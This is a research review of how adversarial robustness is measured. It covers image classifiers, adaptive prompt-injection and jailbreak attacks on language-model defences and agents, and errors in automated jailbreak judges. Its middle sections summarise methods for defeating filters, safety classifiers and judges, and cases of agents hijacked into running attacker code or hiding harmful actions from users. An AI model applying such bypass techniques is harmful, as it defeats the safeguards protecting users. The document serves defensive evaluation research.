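Three of the four components made the network less robust than adversarial training alone. Adversarial training uses an attack to generate its examples, and a component that masks the gradients weakens that attack too, so the network learns to withstand only weak adversarial inputs. K-winners-take-all deliberately masks gradients by making the loss jump between plateaus when the image changes slightly, which makes the gradient at any single point useless. Tramèr and colleagues recovered the overall slope by averaging gradients over 20,000 random nearby points.

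Masking doesn't explain every failure. The Mixup inference paper tested an adaptive attack, but that attack averaged the results of several separate attacks that had each failed. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient at every step instead. They also examined a defence built from adversarially trained detectors, whose developers "seemed to have done everything right", and at first expected it to hold. But the developers' attack maximised the wrong quantity. To get an image past one version of the defence, an attacker has to raise one wrong detector's score above all the others. The original attack didn't require that score to exceed the true class's, and it would have counted raising every score equally as progress. A better objective cut robust accuracy from 55% to 37%. More computing would not have fixed the original attack, because an image could maximise its objective without fooling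 the defence.

Each of these retests required experts and new code. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, automated as much of the work as they could. Two of the four attacks in their AutoAttack are versions of projected gradient descent with no settings for the user to choose. One of them maximises a ratio of differences between logits, which stays the same if a developer multiplies every logit by 40. The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label and appears to cope with some masked gradients. The fourth uses no gradients at all. Every setting is the same for all datasets, models and norms, so developers cannot weaken the test by choosing poor settings. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original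 paper had reported, often by more than 10%.

Tramèr and colleagues had written a month earlier that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. The two positions are compatible if AutoAttack is treated as a minimum test. It catches evaluations that searched too briefly and many defences that mask gradients, but its fixed objectives do not account for a separate detector or an unusual rule for combining networks. AutoAttack can therefore rule a defence out, but researchers still need to try to break any defence that passes. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no current defence satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness across the attacks that matter for deployed systems.

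### Disputes about the test itself

AutoAttack fixes an attack's settings, but the results can still depend on whose code a tester runs. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises AttackBench, a benchmark that ran 102 attacks on nine networks with the same limit on computation for each attack. For every network, AttackBench combines the best results of all the attacks and scores each attack by how close it comes to them across all perturbation budgets. One of AutoAttack's own components, the self-tuning version of projected gradient descent, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. These scores aren't success rates, but a defence tested with the weaker version would look much more robust. The paper attributes such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss, so readers need to know which implementation of an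 attack was used. The scores are also relative, so an attack isn't marked down for missing an adversarial input that all the others miss too.

A second dispute concerns the single budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, published in July 2026, replace it with a curve. For each image x, their attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error and record its size, d(x). Robust accuracy at any budget is then the share of images whose recorded size is larger:

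$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{\#\{x: d(x)>\varepsilon\}}{\#\{x\}}.$$

If a classifier starts to misclassify four images at changes of 2, 5, 9 and 12 levels, its robust accuracy is 75% at a budget of 4, 50% at 8 and 25% at 10.

Scionis and colleagues used 17 robust models to find the best combination of attacks for a given amount of computation, then tested it on 13 others. With the largest amount of computation, it matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve on 12 of the 13 models for l2 changes and on 10 for l-infinity changes. The largest gap at a standard budget was on an ImageNet model under l2, where robust accuracy was 20.3% against AutoAttack and 15.5% against the new combination. At the standard l-infinity budgets, however, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 percentage points on average, and the new combination matched or beat it on only five of the 13 models.

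Rankings also depended on the budget. Over the range tested, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under l2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under l-infinity. Some reshuffling is inevitable because the curve at a budget of zero is ordinary accuracy, and under l-infinity only one pair of models changed places beyond the standard budget, so this affects existing leaderboards less than the counts suggest. The choice of norm mattered more. The CIFAR-10 model with the best l-infinity curve kept 66.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, but only 9.1% when the budget limited the total size of the changes (the l1 norm) to 12.

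The curves give more information than AutoAttack's single figure, and a tester can choose how much computation to spend. But all the attacks used to produce them follow gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients, which were the main problem in 2018. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack, which gives some protection against overrating such defences.

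Jung and Szyller, in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (November 2026), object that robust accuracy, as an average, hides the weakest images. They borrowed a technique from privacy research, in which auditors plant marked examples, called canaries, in the training data. Here a canary is a training image with a deliberately wrong label. Jung and Szyller picked 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set, that a reference model placed close to the boundary between two classes. They changed each label to that model's second choice and trained a new classifier with a defence. Then they took the canaries that the classifier had learned to mislabel and tested whether a small change to the image would make it predict the true label.

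The adversarially trained classifier mislabelled 337 of the 500 canaries as intended. An attack limited to perturbations of 8/255 restored the true label for 91.10% of those 337, and half that limit was enough for 61.13%. By comparison, a conventional attack succeeded on 36.82% of correctly labelled test images. Two variants of adversarial training had nearly the same robust accuracy, but the attack restored the true label for 88.59% of mislabelled canaries with one and 64.29% with the other. Jung and Szyller conclude that standard evaluation can miss systematic failures.

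Their control experiment weakens that interpretation. They matched each canary with an ordinary training image of the same class, about as close to the boundary, and left its label unchanged. The classifier still gave 119 of these 500 images the reference model's second choice, and the attack restored the true label for 118 of them, with smaller changes on average than the canaries needed. So the planted labels increased the number of images the audit could flip, but did not make those images easy to flip. The 91% and the 37% also measure different events, since the canary attack pushes an image towards its correct label, while a real attacker pushes it away.

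A developer can use the audit to look for weak spots that an average hides, which AutoAttack does not do. But the audit requires retraining the model on altered data, so nobody can apply it to a finished classifier. It attacked adversarially trained models with 20 steps of projected gradient descent, so its results also provide little evidence about whether AutoAttack's search is strong enough.

Jung and Szyller also applied the audit to two certified defences. These give each image a certified radius, and the prediction is guaranteed, either by proof or with stated confidence, to stay the same for any change up to that size. Canaries had much smaller radii than ordinary images. Under randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, the average l2 radius was 0.061 for canaries and 0.449 for ordinary images. Under CROWN-IBP, which tracks how far a change can spread through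 the network, the average l-infinity radius was 0.0090 for canaries and 0.0459 for ordinary images. No attack succeeded inside a certified radius. About 4.6% of the CROWN-IBP canaries had a radius of zero, so the method guaranteed nothing for them.

### What a failed attack proves

These tests give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, however many attacks fail, so comparisons between defences can be wrong too. Scionis and colleagues suggest that a developer can save computation by first testing a new model with little computation and rejecting it if its curve already lies below that of an established model tested in full. More computation can only lower the new model's curve, but a stronger attack might also lower the established model's curve. In early 2018, the measured robust accuracy of thermometer encoding with adversarial training was 80%, and that of adversarial training alone was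 about 47%. A developer who followed the rule would have rejected adversarial training alone, although it was the more robust defence.

An attack can establish robust accuracy exactly only when that accuracy is zero. In other cases, testers can look for signs that the bound is close to the truth. After Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the detector defence's robust accuracy to 37%, they doubled the number of steps and used ten restarts, and it fell by only one more percentage point. They also pointed to the simplicity of both the defence and the attack. Extending the search in this way can reveal that it stopped too early, but not that it was optimising the wrong quantity, in which case the result may also stay nearly constant at a figure that is too high.

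## Language-model defences against attackers who adapt

By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence for an image classifier also designed an attack against it, but many who later built defences for language models did not. They tested their defences against published lists of jailbreaks and prompt injections, or ran a general-purpose attack with little computation and without adapting it to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) call this strictly worse than the practice of a decade earlier. Their team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences with methods fitted to each. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

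### Twelve defences and four ways of searching

The defences belong to four families:

- Prompting defences add text to the model's instructions. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. RPO adds a protective text that an algorithm has tuned against known jailbreaks.
- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model on examples of attacks.
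- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are separate classifiers that inspect what goes into the model or comes out of it.
- Secret-knowledge defences depend on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if that model fails. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times.

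Every attack in the study repeats the same loop of proposing texts, scoring how close each comes to the goal, keeping the best, and using them to propose better ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways. Gradient search works much as it does for images, but they used it only against RPO because gradients are an unreliable guide for text. In reinforcement learning, an attacking language model makes five attempts per session and receives the response and a score after each. Training then updates the model's weights using the scores from many sessions. In evolutionary search, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, for up to 800 queries. The fourth method was a contest with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part, and they could watch each agent's reasoning and actions as it responded.

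The attackers had white-box access, saw the final text and the model's probabilities for each output, or saw only the final text. The reinforcement-learning attacker also received the method section of the paper that described the defence, and the search against filters also received each filter's confidence score.

The original papers used different benchmarks, and the team mostly kept to them. It tested the two jailbreak defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. It tested eight of the ten prompt-injection defences on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles email, files and chat. AgentDojo's fixed attack template serves as the static test. The table compares this template with evolutionary search on 80 cases, counting the search as successful in a case if any of its queries works.

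| Defence | Model | Static attack | Adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 39% |
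| Model Armor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| None | Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 57% |
| MetaSecAlign | Llama 3.3 70B, retrained | 5% (developers: 2%) | 96% | 73% |

PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate, at 71%, but the agent it protected completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. A filter that blocks that much legitimate work will stop some attacks by accident. Against MELON on Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence, and 95% once the attacker had the paper and the code.

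The four defences outside the table did no better. Reinforcement learning got past RPO in 98% of cases, and gradient search did so in 96%. Reinforcement learning also succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The attacker bypassed Data Sentinel in every case, although its developers had reported almost no missed attacks. The hijacked model did the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended one.

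The jump from the static to the adaptive column comes partly from the search getting up to 800 tries, while the template gets one. The search rarely needed that many. In the cases where it succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 46, depending on the defence.

The static test was even less informative on GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The template never worked on it, with or without a defence, so a developer who tested any of the seven add-on defences there would have reported a perfect score even if the defence did nothing. The search broke the undefended GPT-5 Mini in 75% of cases, and in 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness, which fits the other models they tried but is hard to reconcile with a drop of 28 percentage points on 80 cases. They expect that a larger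 budget would close the gap, but they didn't test this.

Nasr and colleagues also deliberately left out one kind of defence, in which an agent fixes its whole plan before reading any untrusted material so that an injected instruction can't add a step. Most of the attacks they chose would be certain to fail against such an agent. They object that these designs suit only a limited set of tasks. That is a real limitation, but the study's results don't show that such designs can be broken.

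### What a breakable defence is worth

Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on the attacker's computation. A developer could fairly object that real attackers give up, but the study tested whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. A defence may rely on the computation needed to break it if no existing technology can deliver that much, as with encryption. A day's work for a cluster of graphics chips doesn't meet that standard. The query counts answer the objection better, because most successful searches were short and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The query limit matters more for GPT-5 Mini, where the attack still failed after all 800 queries in a quarter of the undefended cases.

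The results also can't be used to rank the twelve defences. The 98% against RPO refers to harmful answers and the 96% against MetaSecAlign to hijacked actions, and the two figures come from different attacks. Nasr and colleagues concede this. They wanted to show that current evaluations mislead, which only requires each defence to fail a better test than the one its developers ran.

A filter that an expert can beat may still stop almost everyone else. Nasr and colleagues accept this, calling filters a useful but limited part of a defence. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) offers some support from a ten-day contest with 217 active players. About 98% solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. The last task may also have been harder in other ways, and some players may have stopped before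 reaching it.

The human contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* included a more direct comparison, because participants attacked the same task with and without a defence and didn't know which was which. MELON lowered the share of submissions that succeeded on five of six models. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, the rate was 11.1% without MELON and 0.4% with it. With the PromptGuard filter, the rate was higher on five of six models, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash it rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter is unlikely to make an agent easier to hijack, so the rise probably reflects who attacked which version and what they had already learned. The same factors may have contributed to MELON's improvement, though a fall from 11.1% to 0.4% is hard to explain by them alone.

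### Large public contests

The largest contest on record ran for a month in spring 2025. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, report that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built from 22 language models, in 44 simulated settings such as shopping and healthcare. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. (The 19 systems that Casper and Mindermann mention are the models in a benchmark that the organisers later built from the winning attacks.)

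The contest's attack success rate depended on how it was counted. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, and the average rate per user session was 12.7%. The rate by forbidden behaviour was 100%, because every model eventually carried out every behaviour that the contest targeted.

Instructions hidden in outside material worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. When Zou and colleagues replayed 4,700 of the best attacks, a single query produced violations for 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model, and ten queries raised the rate to nearly 100% for most models. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models tended to work on less robust ones too, and more capable models were not reliably harder to break.

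*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later contest with a stricter goal. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave its user a final answer with no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept growing in proportion to attempts until the end, so the attackers weren't running out of ideas. The overall rate of 3.2% is close to the earlier contest's 3.4%, but the rules, models and participants all differed, so the similar rates don't show that robustness stayed the same.

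### People and automated attackers

Nasr and colleagues compared their evolutionary search with human participants on 29 AgentDojo scenarios. The search succeeded on 69% and the participants together on 100%. The search had a single run, while there were up to 500 participants, and a scenario counted as broken if any of them broke it. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would have improved the search's result considerably. The comparison therefore shows only that a crowd beat a single run, which is weaker evidence than a general finding that people beat programs.

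By July 2026, OpenAI had an automated attacker that did better than human contestants. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to attack a varied set of models while those models trained to resist it. The training used roughly as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. The team took scenarios from the contest of Dziemian and colleagues, removed the human-written attacks and had language models write new ones against GPT-5.1. An ordinary GPT-5.5 with no access to the target did about as well as the human contestants. GPT-Red, which could test and revise its attacks, did substantially better.

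GPT-Red had some advantages in this comparison. It had trained against earlier OpenAI models, though not on these scenarios, and the contestants had not saved any attacks for a rematch. Wallace and colleagues add that the result doesn't make GPT-Red universally better, since people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red never would.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When the team replayed the human attacks from the 2025 contest, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. GPT-Red itself, attacking afresh in the same scenarios, succeeded less than 4% of the time. On harder sets of attacks and tasks kept out of training, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. (Why training on a fixed set of attacks often fails to protect against new ones is a separate question.)

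A different attacker then did much better against the same generation of models. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) first tested two existing trained attackers on two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra. Both attackers scored 0%, because they learn from successful attacks and never produced one. The researchers then trained a small attacking model, starting with easier targets. Within ten tries per case, it succeeded in 93.8% of 560 cases on Luna and 45.0% on Terra. It also reached 47.3% on the newer GPT-6-Luna, which was not used in its training.

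Yin and colleagues used a different benchmark from OpenAI's, so their 45% doesn't refute the figure of under 4%. Their two zeros are more useful, because they show that a tester with only the older attackers would have rated two models almost perfectly robust. The attacks would have failed because their search had no signal to follow, much as happens with gradient masking in image classifiers.

Automated attackers now match people at finding a working attack in a given scenario, at least where a developer spends heavily on training. It is less clear how many kinds of attack they try. According to *AutoPI* (2026), designers have begun to reward them for varied attacks as well as successful ones, but Google has published no figures on the range of attacks tried by the system that uses this approach for Gemini 4.

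### Rates for recent models

Attackers' success rates against some models have fallen quickly. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports success rates after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test of 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 2.0% for Opus 5, and 2.6% and 2.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. No attack worked on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The attacks may have changed between the tests of Opus 4.5 and the later models, which would make the size of the improvement uncertain.

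The setting can affect whether an attack succeeds as much as the model does. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

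Jailbreak tests show the same difference between old attacks and adaptive ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests, using four families of automated attack. The models blocked almost all static attempts to disguise a request. Most of the successful attacks were ones that revised themselves after each refusal.

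### No successes in 720 runs

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many users of Claude Code, its coding agent. In this mode a classifier, rather than the user, approves or blocks each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes a prompt-injection test that the company commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The firm ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode or against two other Claude models, but 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode.

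A score of zero doesn't mean a risk of zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the success probability at which n independent runs would all fail just 5% of the time:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

The bound is 0.42% for 720 independent runs. But if all ten runs of a scenario always have the same outcome, the repeats add no information, so n is 72 and the bound is 4.1%.

The Opus 4.5 figures give a reason to distrust the lower bound. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time, but the measured figure was 63%. Attacks evidently succeed early in some scenarios and fail repeatedly in others, so ten runs of one scenario provide less information than one run each of ten different scenarios.

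Both bounds assume that future attacks resemble the tested ones. The tested attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that the published results leave out, so the test measured how well attacks carry over to newer models. The test also provides little evidence about auto mode itself, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was already 0.09% without the extra safeguards. If that average covers the same three models, only two of 2,160 runs succeeded, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to block.

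Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, responded to the announcement by asking for more independent confirmation. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that he had got Opus 5 in auto mode to run an attacker's code, starting from a request to summarise a web page. In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley reports that two versions of the attack each succeeded in three of five runs and a third succeeded in four of five. The pooled success rate is 10 of 15, with a 95% confidence interval of about 38% to 88% if the runs were independent.

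Rehberger called his results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive", according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. He said Anthropic replied that the behaviour was working as designed, and that auto mode relies on a best-effort classifier and offers no security guarantee. Anthropic had also warned in its announcement that auto mode does not eliminate risk.

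Both results can be right. Willison later accepted a reader's point that Rehberger's attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the agent never obeyed instructions hidden in the page. It encountered a misleading environment and made a series of reasonable-looking choices that ended with the attacker's code running. The commissioned test covered prompt injection, so strictly speaking its result of zero still holds, but the distinction makes no practical difference to the person whose computer runs the code. Rehberger chose both the type of attack and its details with this agent in mind, and a bound calculated from 72 fixed scenarios doesn't apply to an attacker who can do that.

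## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Attack success rates also depend on who or what decides whether an attempt worked. Harm has no formal definition, so each answer the attacked model gives has to be judged. Human review is often impractical because an attack may produce thousands of answers to a single request. Most testers therefore use an automated judge, either a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers or a general-purpose language model with written instructions.

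Testers usually pick a behaviour that the developer forbids, run the attack, and have the judge label the model's answer to each prompt. If the judge flags any answer as harmful, the testers count the attack as successful for that behaviour.

False positives, where the judge flags a harmless answer, make an attack look stronger than it is, while false negatives, where it passes a harmful one, make the defence look stronger. False positives do much more damage when an attack gets many attempts at a request and counts as successful if any answer is flagged. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless answers about 63% of the time.

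### One set of answers, four success rates

Judges also differ in what they measure. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six of them. The HarmBench classifier classifies whether an answer is an instance of the forbidden behaviour. StrongREJECT first checks for a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the answer is. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each.

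Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran four judges on 596 answers, each of which three people had labelled. One was the HarmBench classifier, and the others were small general-purpose models with a short set of instructions. Gao measured each judge's precision (the share of flagged answers that really are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful answers that it flags). Those figures determine the success rate that each judge would have reported:

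| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported success rate | Reported rate × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% | 3% |

By the human labels, the rate was 45%. The last column shows a correction that Gao recommends, which removes the false positives. It works well for the classifier, but it can't restore the harmful answers that the other three judges missed. That requires dividing by recall as well:

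$$\text{true rate}=\text{reported rate}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

Gao did not tune the instructions for the three general-purpose models, so the wording may have caused some of their misses. Even so, a tester who relied on any of them without checking would have reported that the attacked model was much safer than it was.

### 6,642 human labels

The harshest assessment of judges comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a study from March 2026. Its researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and put them to four downloadable models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They used five methods:

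- Direct prompting sends the request unaltered, many times over.
- GCG follows gradients to find text that makes the model more likely to start by agreeing.
- GCG-REINFORCE also uses a judge's scores to guide that search.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request after each failure.
- Best-of-N makes small random changes to the request, up to 10,000 times, and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful.

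A version of StrongREJECT scored the answers, and people then labelled 6,642 that it had flagged. Only 1,437 of those, or 22%, were harmful. (The March version swaps the percentages, printing 78% beside the 1,437 harmful answers and 22% beside the 5,205 harmless ones.) The share was this low even though the labellers defined harm broadly. They counted partial compliance, as well as instructions that wouldn't work, as long as the model was trying to comply.

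The researchers correct success rates by multiplying them by precision, as Gao does. With a precision of 22%, a reported success rate of 80% becomes

$$0.80\times 0.22\approx 0.18.$$

The pooled 22% is only an illustration, because precision varied with the attack and the model. That variation can reverse a ranking. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction. Best-of-N draws so many answers that the judge has thousands of chances to make a mistake.

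The study also recommends collecting several flagged answers for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first. If each flag has a 22% chance of being right and the errors are independent, ten flags include at least one truly harmful answer with probability

$$1-0.78^{10}\approx 0.92.$$

The assumption that the flags are independent is generous. Suppose instead that the flags for any one behaviour are either all right or all wrong, and that they are right for 22% of behaviours. Then the probability stays at 22% even with ten flags. The true figure is probably somewhere between 22% and the figure under independence, since the researchers found that judges did much better on some behaviours than on others. A person who reads the ten answers doesn't need to make any assumption about independence.

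The researchers then tested four other judges: the HarmBench classifier, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. They used 2,746 of the labelled answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of the larger Gemma model's. A different threshold wouldn't have made JailJudge reliable on the Llama model's answers, because the probability that it scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

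Asking several judges didn't help much either, because a majority vote can't correct mistakes that the judges share. For some behaviours, the four were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. When three judges had all mislabelled an answer, the fourth usually did too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that three of the judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on answers that every other judge had got wrong. If their errors had been independent, the two ranges would have been about the same.

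### How far the chance-level result reaches

The study's main weakness is that people labelled only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged. The researchers did this to save money, because most attempts end in an obvious refusal. But it means the study can't measure how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed, and StrongREJECT's chance-level accuracy holds only for the flagged answers.

A judge's measured accuracy can depend heavily on which answers it is tested on. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 answers, of which 900 are plain refusals that any judge would recognise. StrongREJECT flags the other 100, and a second judge labels half of those correctly. The second judge's accuracy is 50% on the flagged answers and 95% on all 1,000. A tester who wants to know how many reported successes are real needs the judge's precision, and the 95% accuracy is a very poor guide to it.

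Mu got very different results on other data. On 400 answers that included refusals, the HarmBench classifier agreed with human labels 88.3% of the time, StrongREJECT 89.5% and JADES 92.3%. A second set contained 330 answers and no refusals. People had labelled 73 of them (also 22%) as successful jailbreaks, and StrongREJECT still matched the human labels 93.0% of the time. So leaving out refusals does not by itself reduce judges' accuracy to chance.

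Mu's accuracy figures make the judges look slightly better than they are, because a judge that called all 330 answers failures would have scored 78%. One of the six judges, from the benchmark JailbreakBench, scored 85.5%, but more than a third of the answers it flagged were not successful jailbreaks. Mu also ran StrongREJECT's instructions on a newer and larger language model instead of the small trained scorer that supplied the flags in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, and all 330 answers came from a single model, GPT-4o mini. Either difference could explain much of the gap between the two studies' results. Judges can clearly do better than chance, but a judge's accuracy on one set of answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

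### Judges that miss harm

*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) found large errors in the opposite direction. Eight language models each labelled the same 900 answers as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The judges labelled between 1.0% and 24.8% of a Qwen model's answers as compliance. Of 900 answers from a Gemma model, Llama 3.1 8B labelled none as compliance, while Claude Opus 5 labelled 179.

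Llama 3.1 8B nevertheless agreed with the study's reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of the Gemma model's answers. But the reference judge labelled 71.6% of these answers as refusals, so a judge that labelled every answer a refusal would have agreed almost as often. Of the 128 answers that the reference judge labelled compliant, Llama 3.1 8B labelled 96 as evasion and 32 as refusal.

Bin Safi attributes the failure to small judges reacting to style. Many jailbreaks wrap a request in a story or a historical account, and the judges' instructions described evasion partly in terms of fiction and disclaimers. Two of the small judges never gave the right label to compliant answers with a fictional frame. The explanation fits the data, but Bin Safi didn't test it by changing the instructions. Size alone doesn't account for the failure, since a 21-billion-parameter OpenAI model labelled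 slightly more answers as compliant than the 117-billion-parameter model in the same family.

The reference judge can't be treated as ground truth either. Volunteers labelled samples of the same answers and put compliance at 27.1% and 28.2% for the two models, while the reference judge put it at 16.5% and 14.9% on the same items. The samples were small, but they suggest that even the better judges counted too few successes.

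One of the study's proposals is to publish how often the judge used each label, which takes no extra work. As judge, Llama 3.1 8B labelled the Gemma model's responses as 720 refusals, 180 evasions and no compliance. Anyone who saw those counts would want to read some of the responses labelled as evasions. An overall agreement rate hides the problem, and so would a two-way label that merged evasion with refusal.

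Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested how the style of an answer affects four judges. They had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. A person confirmed that the rewriting had changed almost none of the correct labels. Bullet points made the judges slightly more accurate. The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the 50 harmful answers in their original form and 36% when they were rewritten as stories. For WildGuard, another of the judges, the share rose from 2% to 12%.

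The researchers also attacked the judges. All the attacks described below left the harmful text in place. WildGuard was the most accurate of the four judges on the original answers, but it missed all 50 harmful answers when the researchers placed harmless text before and after each one. The HarmBench classifier missed fewer until they added a very long harmless passage, which raised its miss rate to 94%. Gao found the same classifier hard to fool with short additions, although an attack that used its gradients reversed 21 of 30 correct verdicts.

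Someone who wants harmful instructions gains nothing by fooling a researcher's judge, so attacks on judges matter more when a company uses the same kind of model as a filter in a product, or when a developer can benefit from a good score. An automated search can also exploit a judge without anyone intending it to, if it maximises the judge's score.

### Correcting a reported rate

Epidemiologists met this problem long ago, because a medical test also produces false positives and false negatives. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply their solution to language models. Let θ be the true success rate, s the share of harmful answers that the judge flags (its recall) and f the share of harmless answers that it flags. The expected reported rate is then

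$$p=s\theta+f(1-\theta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{p-f}{s-f}.$$

In the first equation, the direction of the error depends on the true rate. The reported rate is too high when few attacks succeed, because the classifier has many harmless answers to flag by mistake, and too low when most succeed, because it misses more harmful answers than it wrongly flags harmless ones. In the test by Eiras and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier flagged 88% of harmful answers and 22% of harmless ones. With those rates, it would report a 22% success rate even if every attack had failed. A defence that cut the true rate from 50% to 10% would appear to cut it from 55% to 29%.

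Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, published the error rates needed for this correction. The team, from the research group FAR.AI, labelled 600 jailbreak attempts by hand, including some that their judge had passed as safe. The judge combined three separate scores and flagged an answer only if all three were high enough. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. A reported success rate of 40% would therefore correspond to a true rate of about 51%.

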